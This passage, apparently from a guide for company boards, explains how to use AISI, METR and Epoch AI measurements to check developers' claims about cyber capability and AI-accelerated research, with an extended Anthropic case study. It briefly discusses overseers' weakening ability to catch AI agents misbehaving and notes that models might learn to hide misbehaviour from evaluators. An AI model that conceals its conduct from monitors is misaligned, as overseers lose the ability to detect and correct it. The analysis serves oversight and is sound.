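AISI's work also helps a board estimate roughly how long a dangerous ability will stay with a few companies. In 2025, the institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber tests. By December 2026, Haigh was citing AISI's reporting for a gap of four to six months and forecast that open models comparable to Astra would arrive during 2027. But when AISI measured the narrower gap, it warned that the finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

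### Publications since September 2026

AISI said in the Trends Report that it aimed to publish regular editions, but no second edition had appeared by early December 2026. It has published reports on single subjects, including Zero Energy. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track how easily an overseer can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

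The government also published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted the letter's conclusion, which is a forecast rather than a measurement, to a parliamentary committee that day. AISI believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

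The letter isn't fully independent evidence about the companies either. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it includes figures that Anthropic and OpenAI shared, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August, and AISI acknowledges that much of its data comes from developers' own assessments. If Anthropic's directors took the 26% in a government letter as outside confirmation, they would be checking the company's figure against itself.

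A government series can be slow to be updated, as the cyber time horizon shows. When ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* summarised AISI's findings at the end of November, the latest doubling time was still the one from February, accompanied by a statement that newer models were improving even faster.

### The US Center and other institutes

AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models and has a role in the government's plans for testing them before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

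A board can't currently use the U.S. Center for AI Safety's work as a reference series because the center has stopped publishing. Congress began asking in August 2026 why reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had suddenly stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Earlier reports are still evidence about the models they covered, but they can't show how fast models have improved since. If the center has tested a company's model privately, directors can ask management for the findings, though these would cover only one model and wouldn't show a trend.

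The center may not resume publishing soon. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that this could lead the government to alter or mute findings in the industry's favour. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

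Governments have so far agreed more on cooperation than on a common set of published scores. In May 2026, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to work together on good evaluation practice and to share research findings. AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published a summary of where its members agree about evaluations and which questions remain open. Common methods could eventually let a board compare results from several countries. Until then, results from institutes that use different tasks, token limits and harnesses don't form one series.

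### What government testing adds and what it depends on

For a board, the main advantage of AISI's reports is that AISI gets early access to models, under voluntary agreements with the large developers. AISI can also draw on other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of Zero Energy. It can publish a result in a sensitive field without publishing the tasks, though this makes the result harder to check.

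Some tests run with the developer's safeguards off. AISI tested the Astra models this way on Zero Energy, so its results are closer to what a capability threshold usually refers to, which is what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards or stole it. They don't describe what a customer can do with the public version. Staff who compare these results with internal ones need to confirm that the company's tests also ran without safeguards, because otherwise refusals will make the company's model look less capable.

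An institute with early access to a model may still publish its results late. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and AISI published the Zero Energy result three months later. Only results shared privately with OpenAI could have arrived in time to inform the release decision. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions plans to test other companies' models. Directors at Anthropic or Google can't yet use the range to see how far their models are from Astra.

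AISI's priorities also change. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) sets out the larger role AISI took on in October 2026 in developing technical practices that could later become formal standards. This work may help boards in other ways, but AISI has not committed to repeating any measurement at fixed intervals. It has already moved from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, and from The Last Ones to harder ranges. Each change interrupts the record, as happens when developers replace their own saturated tests.

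AISI can lose access to new models. In September 2026, news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That month, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. A model can therefore be missing from AISI's results because of a dispute between governments. A board that plans to check a projection against the institute's next cyber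 result needs a second series of measurements in case that result is never published.

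## Choose a series for each risk and check its independence

A backup series is useful only if it measures the same risk and doesn't rely on the same tests. The table compares the three main sources: METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's capability index and AISI's reports.

| | Time horizons | Capability index | AISI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hours of skilled human work, at 50% or 80% success | Points on a scale with an arbitrary zero | Success rates, scores relative to experts, and task length for cyber |
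| Domain | Software, machine learning and cyber security | General, but strongest in programming and maths | Cyber security, biology, chemistry, self-replication and safeguards |
| Models covered | Selected public models | 264 in September 2026 | Over 30 unnamed models in the Trends Report, named ones in some later reports |
| Access before release | Sometimes, by agreement with the developer | Seldom, because it mostly collects published scores | Often, under voluntary agreements |
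| Delay after release | From under a month to several months | Sometimes none | Three months for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy |
| Public data and code | Enough to refit the trend, but most tasks are private | Scores and code | Mostly combined results |
| Stated uncertainty | 95% interval | 90% interval, except for the two anchor models | Intervals for some results |
| Revisions | New task sets, with only some older models recalculated | Any update can change every score | No fixed schedule, and the tests change as models improve |

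Staff shouldn't compare the widths of METR's and Epoch AI's intervals directly, because one set uses 95% intervals and the other uses 90%. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval is about 19% wider than a 90% interval for the same data. Staff should also record which tests an index score includes. Epoch AI's overview page gives a total of 41 benchmarks, but its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 in September 2026.

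### Which series fits which risk

METR's time horizons are the closest match for automated AI research. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) calls it an important limitation that all the tasks in the original series involved software engineering or research, but that narrow focus is an advantage for this risk. METR's November 2026 update is also relevant because it includes more open-ended tasks.

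Epoch AI's general index is a reasonable second choice. Staff should use it to check claims about the rate of progress, even when the software index looks like a better fit. The software index can't show whether progress in software has doubled in speed, because Epoch AI's method scales every specialist index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one (*Domain-specific ECI*). A specialist index can still show a sudden jump, or a family of models that has become unusually good at one kind of work.

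For cyber attacks, AISI's simulated networks come closest to the danger itself, and its cyber time horizon gives a trend. Epoch AI's cyber index covers named models and is based on public scores. It now uses 34 cyber benchmarks that are not in the general index, up from about fifteen in the June analysis, but it may be updated later than the general index. Epoch's cyber index is weakest at measuring how well models find unknown flaws. A possible supplement is the Cyber Weapon Index from the consultancy Booz Allen, which describes it as a recurring measurement of leading models. One of its scores covers finding flaws in real software, and another measures how far a model gets through a complete attack on its own. Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it benefits commercially if the threat looks serious.

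No regularly updated public series covers biological and chemical weapons. AISI's published trends end with models from October 2025. Epoch AI's index includes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model could help a novice in a laboratory. A board that needs a current figure has to ask for AISI's private results on the company's models or commission a study with human participants. Until it has that figure, the board paper should state that no outside series covers this risk, because substituting a general score would falsely reassure the board.

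Loss of control, in which AI systems act against the people responsible for them, has no such series either. AISI's self-replication results stop in summer 2025. METR's *Why donate?* describes the Frontier Risk Report as a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", and one pilot cannot show a trend.

Even a regular series on loss of control would be hard to interpret, because a falling rate of detected misbehaviour could mean either that models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to hide it. METR considers it impossible to determine whether they had in a traditional test before release, which doesn't give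 evaluators deep enough access to internal systems.

METR focused on capability in that evaluation because it thinks limited ability is currently the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. For now, that makes time horizons a partial substitute. A short horizon is evidence that a model can't carry out a long, complicated plan, whatever its inclinations. If the horizon is long, that evidence is gone, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

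### Why a general index can miss a specific danger

Only two of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's general index, Cybench and ExploitBench, are clearly about cyber security, so a model could get much better at attacking software while its general score barely changed. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score, so a director who followed only the general index would not have seen it.

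Epoch AI measured the later version's seven-month lead against earlier cyber scores, not general ones. The lead shows that a board couldn't have predicted the model's cyber score well even from earlier cyber results, and a general index would have given the board less information. The lead doesn't directly show that cyber ability advanced faster than general ability.

AISI's Zero Energy results provide a more direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra completed the simulated attack every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although Astra scored only about five points higher on the general index. At the recent rate, that gap is only four or five months of progress.

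This could happen without an unusually fast improvement in Astra's underlying cyber skill. If an attack has 30 independent steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the whole attack from about 4% (0.9³⁰) to about 74% (0.99³⁰). Modest progress on each step can therefore produce a sudden change in what an attacker can achieve. A capability threshold usually refers to the complete attack, so directors need a test of that too.

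General scores carry some information about specific skills. When Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. At 0.68, the ranking on one test accounts for a little under half of the variation in ranks on the other (0.68² is 0.46). General scores are therefore good enough for deciding which new models to test first for a dangerous skill, but not for concluding that a model lacks it.

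### How to tell whether two sources are separate

A second measurement is valuable because its errors may differ from those of the first. If two equally uncertain estimates have unrelated errors, their average is about 29% less uncertain than either one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is only about 5% less uncertain. Staff therefore need to find out what two series have in common before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

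Copied figures are the easiest overlap to find. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* states that its values come directly from METR's analysis, so that page and METR's own are one source. If their values differ, one page probably uses an older version of the data.

Shared tests are harder to notice. METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's general index, so the index isn't fully independent of METR. METR's result is a small part of the evidence for a model with 20 benchmark scores, but could be a quarter of it for a model with only four. Because Epoch AI's code is public, staff can remove METR's results and recalculate the index. If the company's position or the trend hardly changes, they can treat METR and the recalculated index as separate evidence, at least in their data.

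Epoch AI called the 90% acceleration it found in April 2024 consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Both results show acceleration, but their dates differ by six months and their sizes by more than a factor of two. If the index included any METR scores at the time, the agreement would be slightly less informative.

The overlap is larger in cyber security. Epoch AI's June analysis included AISI's four levels of hacking challenges and two of its simulated networks. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's improvement to results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and SCONE-Bench, a set of flawed blockchain programs that Anthropic assembled. AISI's results on those networks therefore can't independently confirm that the model was seven months ahead. If Anthropic's board wanted to check a company claim with this index, staff would need to remove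 SCONE-Bench as well. Most of the remaining evidence would then come from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and the already wide interval would probably get wider.

Converting a score into another unit doesn't create a second measurement either. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's version of the capability index to estimate time horizons for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The estimates are in hours, like METR's, but they don't come from running METR's tasks. If management showed the board both the index score and a time horizon calculated from it, the two would agree because one came from the other.

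A statistician who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI wrote that post, and notes that it uses only public information. Working with both is not improper, since few people specialise in the subject. But specialists who work for several organisations may carry the same assumptions from one to the next, so agreement on method is weaker evidence than agreement between separately designed tests.

### Funding, access and the right to edit

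Outside evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate for access to models. Directors should ask whether the terms of that access could change a result, keep it from being published, or only make it harder to check.

OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol mainly creates a risk that some conclusions go unpublished. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the post for confidential information, not approve its conclusions. METR reports that it changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish only the parts that relied solely on information that had since become public. It told readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", although it considered the arrangement an excellent step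 forward.

METR can publish a time horizon for a public model without relying on confidential material, so that measurement is fairly well protected. A warning based on confidential material is less protected, so if METR publishes no warning, directors can't assume it had none to give. They can ask management whether the company objected to any part of a draft.

METR has sometimes described what a company's review removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details and wording from a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they can see what kind of evidence is missing.

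Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment were much more extensive and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report supports the claim that reviewers given access can still criticize the developer. METR published both its original and its updated review, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two versions.

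An evaluator that depends on a company's fees may be reluctant to risk losing it as a customer. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says that the organisation has not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does depend on the companies for a significant amount of free computing on their models, which they could stop providing, but it can't spend this on salaries. METR also competes with these companies for staff, which may limit how many models it can evaluate.

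Epoch AI has closer financial links to developers. Google DeepMind funded the paper that introduced the method behind the capability index, and two Google DeepMind researchers, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, were among its authors. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product over which it has full rights. Google's involvement could have influenced the choice of method, perhaps unintentionally. But outsiders can read the method, run the code and test whether another reasonable choice would favour Google less, which they can't do for a private review.

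OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath and received access to most of the original problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept some back for independent testing, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement. OpenAI's access makes its scores harder to compare with those of companies that never saw the problems, even if OpenAI didn't train on them. The funding doesn't make the problems easier or the scoring less accurate, and the access has a limited effect on the general index because each model contributes at most two FrontierMath scores, one for the hardest problems and one for the rest. A board comparing its company with OpenAI can have staff recalculate the index without the FrontierMath scores.

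### A selection procedure

Staff can choose the series in five steps, before they see the result.

1. Write down the claim, the risk it concerns and the date on which to check it.
2. Choose the series whose tasks most resemble the dangerous activity. If there is none, record that and stop.
3. Choose a second series, list the tests it shares with the first and with the company's own evaluations, and recalculate it without them where possible.
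4. Record who paid for each series, who could edit or block it, and how the board will get a result that isn't public.
5. Decide which result would contradict the claim.

Suppose a developer tells its board in December 2026 that a model due in April 2027 will be no better at attacking networks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The completed record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A level claim about network attacks, to check in April 2027 |
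| Main series | AISI's Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed |
| Second series | Epoch AI's cyber index |
| Shared tests to remove | AISI's hacking challenges and networks, and any tests the developer ran or built itself |
| Access | AISI tests by voluntary agreement, and management will pass its private results to the board |
| Data version | Results published by December 2026, with the model version, token limit and safeguard settings |
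| Contradicting result | Five or more completed attacks in ten runs, or a cyber index interval entirely above GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| If neither result arrives | The board treats the claim as unchecked |

Requiring five completed attacks makes it less likely that the result is due to luck. Suppose the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally capable, and AISI runs each ten times. If only one of the 20 runs succeeds, there is a 50% chance that it was the new model's. If five succeed, the chance that all five were the new model's is under 2%. A single success would still matter for safety, because it would show that the new model can complete the attack, but it would be weak evidence that the new model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

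AISI is planning a corrected version of Zero Energy. If the new model fails it, staff should check whether GPT-6 Astra can still complete it. If Astra fails too, the test no longer separates Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new model's failure is not evidence for management's claim.

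## Put internal and outside scores on one scale: the Anthropic case

AISI runs every model on the same simulated network, so a board can compare two Zero Energy results directly. It can't do this with most internal figures, because a company tests its models on its own tasks, many of them secret, and a score on those tasks has no fixed relation to a score on Epoch AI's index. *Linking* puts two such sets of scores on one scale using models or tests that both sets share.

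### How linking works

Released models usually link internal scores to the public scale, because the company has internal scores for them and Epoch AI has public ones. Public benchmarks can also provide the link if the company runs some of them on an unreleased model. An unreleased model with only internal test scores can be placed on the public scale only through other models scored on the same tests.

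If the company and Epoch AI each calculated their own scale, staff need at least two models scored on both to convert between them, because each scale's zero and point size are arbitrary. Similarly, working out how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit takes two temperatures known on both scales.

| Model | Internal score | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Older released model | 40 | 130 |
| Newer released model | 50 | 150 |
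| Unreleased model | 58 | 166 (calculated) |

The released models are 10 points apart on the internal scale and 20 on the public one, so one internal point corresponds to two public points. The unreleased model is 18 internal points above the older model, which puts it at 130 + 2 × 18 = 166 on the public scale.

Now suppose the newer model's public score is two points too high and should be 148. An internal point then equals only 1.8 public points, and the unreleased model's score drops to 162.4. The two-point error grows to 3.6 points, or almost three months of progress at 15 points a year. It grows because the unreleased model scores higher than both common models, as a company's best unreleased model usually does.

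With twenty models scored on both sets of tests, one wrong score would matter much less. Extra models don't help, though, if the relation between the two sets changes over time. For example, a company may start training its models on tasks that resemble its internal tests. Its newest model will then do better on those tests than on others, and the link will convert the difference into extra points on the public scale. Common tests don't help either if models already score near the maximum on them.

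### April 2026: Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not greatly speed up AI research, but Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 7 April, introduced a measure of how fast the company's models improve. If they were not improving faster than before, Anthropic could be reasonably sure that AI was not accelerating their development, but if they were, it would have to find out why.

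Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's public code, combined Epoch AI's scores with its own in one dataset, and calculated a single scale. This removes the separate conversion step, but the result still depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap. The dataset covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic described the link between the two sets as sparse, because they shared few tests and models, and warned against comparing its scores with the public ones. A day later it renamed its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to prevent confusion.

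A claim about the rate of progress is less sensitive to the link than a claim about the level. Stretching the whole scale multiplies the earlier and later slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Errors in the link still matter if they affect old and new models differently, for instance if old models are scored mostly on public tests and new models mostly on internal ones.

Anthropic used a two-piece line, as Ho and colleagues had done, and fitted it to the best scores of the models that had advanced its own frontier. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. But it chose the breakpoint instead of estimating it from the data, and tried one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The resulting ratios varied widely.

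| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The breakpoint matters this much because a single model produced most of the rise. In a simplified example, the trend is 15 points a year and a new model scores six points above it. If the later line starts two months before that model, the trend predicts a gain of 2.5 points and the actual gain is 8.5, a ratio of 3.4. Starting five months before gives a ratio of about 2, and starting a full year before gives 1.4, because the same six points are added to a larger predicted gain. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, so the example is close to the real case.

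Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each past release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The size of the bend varied significantly across these checks. Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, but did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

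### Why Anthropic credited human research

A ratio of 1.86 is just under the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and 4.3 is far above it. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model did not cross the threshold, and gave four reasons why the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews. The people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the claim it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

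Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. The work that produced Mythos Preview took place before the model existed, so any help from AI must have come from its weaker predecessors. This is a fair point about Mythos Preview, but the same delay means that if a model does speed up research, the index won't show it at first.

The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic expected a much smaller effect on overall progress. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, and progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

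Anthropic also investigated early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic based the decision mainly on its daily experience with the model rather than on any of these reasons. The model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

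### From April to September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It placed Opus 4.7 about one point above the trend line through the models up to Opus 4.6, which was within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not count as an advance and did not affect the slope ratio. The result fits the idea that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7.

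In May, METR published its review of the February risk report. It criticised the staff survey and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that could give early warning of such acceleration.

In the August risk report, Anthropic found no jump from Claude Mythos 5 to the unreleased Model 2 comparable to the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, which thezvi equated to about a month of progress. He suspected the score understated the model's abilities, because Anthropic might not have given an internal research tool the broad skills that the index measures.

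The public version of the report put AI's effect on the pace of research at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

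The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. Only a figure close to two suggests that the company will soon need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's directors could tell which figure was meant from the unredacted version.

The estimates remained similar in the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Anthropic still did not consider its threshold met.

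### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had invited METR to check its claims. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, and it used the free computing Anthropic provided mostly for data analysis.

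METR saw AECI scores and individual test results for internal models. It also saw internal surveys, analyses, and records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the amount of code staff wrote. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, limited to topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. The two Anthropic researchers who METR believed knew most about measuring the acceleration met with it often and collected much of the data. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

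METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and are easy to grade. It combines several kinds of evidence, including the AECI calculation.

| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
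| AECI trend for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI trend under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI trend with every developer's models included | 1.4 |

The extremes in the third row make the result look weaker than it is. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out some models, and that almost every version still came out at around two. METR's expectations don't explain the result either. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside METR, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

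The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to interpret. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores trailed its rivals', so part of its rise was catching up. A company catching up improves faster than the industry's frontier. If the best score in the industry rises by 20 points in a year, a company that starts five points behind and finishes in the lead gains 25. If both had previously improved by 15 points a year, the industry's ratio is 1.3 and the company's is 1.7.

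METR's other possible explanation is that rival developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Those models' scores would then overstate their ability, and a trend that includes them would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the acceleration with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's finding but ended up convinced of it.

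### What the unreleased models added

METR's data included Model 2 and its two successors, all internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. The Indian Express lists the successors as Model 3 and Model 4. According to thezvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from the 1.7 in the Haiku system card to 1.9.

The difference is small compared with METR's interval, which contains both values. The internal models matter more for the shape of the trend. With them on the chart, scores keep rising quickly after Mythos Preview, so thezvi considers it untenable to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks one could make that argument with public models alone.

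In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong (dprkay, 2026) noticed that two of the internal models on METR's chart share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the new rate of about 29 points a year, anyone who followed only the released models would have been about three weeks behind on those two dates. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair is two versions of one model, which would help explain the close scores.

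### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Index scores can't show what caused the acceleration, so METR had to rely on other evidence. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By October 2026, however, its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) appropriately qualified the figure with "could be".

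The 80% refers only to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If a 40-fold gain would double the pace of progress, as assumed in April, a 12-fold gain would multiply it by about 1.6. This is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's judgement, but the agreement is weak evidence because people are poor at estimating their own productivity and the 40-fold figure was a guess.

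The researchers METR interviewed mostly described AI as an assistant. One said the team found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. AI did little major research on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. Some researchers gave more credit to people. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

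METR also looked for limits that might end the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data, computing power or ideas for better algorithms, and found no significant ones. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident that there were none.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR's report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

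Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, made the same argument in his public response, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

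He has a point, since publishing a warning about a race along with details that help competitors win it would do some harm. But the same redactions serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and the public's interest in safety, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a particular case. The redactions also removed arguments on both sides. dprkay points to an Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation differs from METR's, but the public can't assess it because it appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

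METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Publishing the evidence would have let others check how much METR's conclusion depended on judgement, though it would not have resolved this uncertainty.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and that the pace could increase further, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI contributed. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the threshold.

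### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

METR published its view of the August risk report on the same day as the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

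After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

A reader could accept all of METR's central figures and still disagree with her. The pace has to be double both the historical rate and the rate expected without AI. METR's estimate of 2 times the historical rate meets the first requirement. But if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress was only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which doesn't meet the second. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical rate to meet both. METR would not find a pace that high surprising, so its evidence can't settle the question.

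According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, but treated the threshold as met in the version of 10 November, five days after METR's publication.

The timing suggests that METR's work influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis, and it based the decision partly on what it expected from future models, which METR's measurement of past progress could not establish. According to Rodriguez, the company did not announce what it would do as a result, saying only that it was evaluating the implications.

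### One jump or a lasting change

The strongest objection Rodriguez found to the AECI result comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. When Ord allows for a jump at that point, he finds that the scores before and after it rise only about 1.4 times as fast as the old trend.

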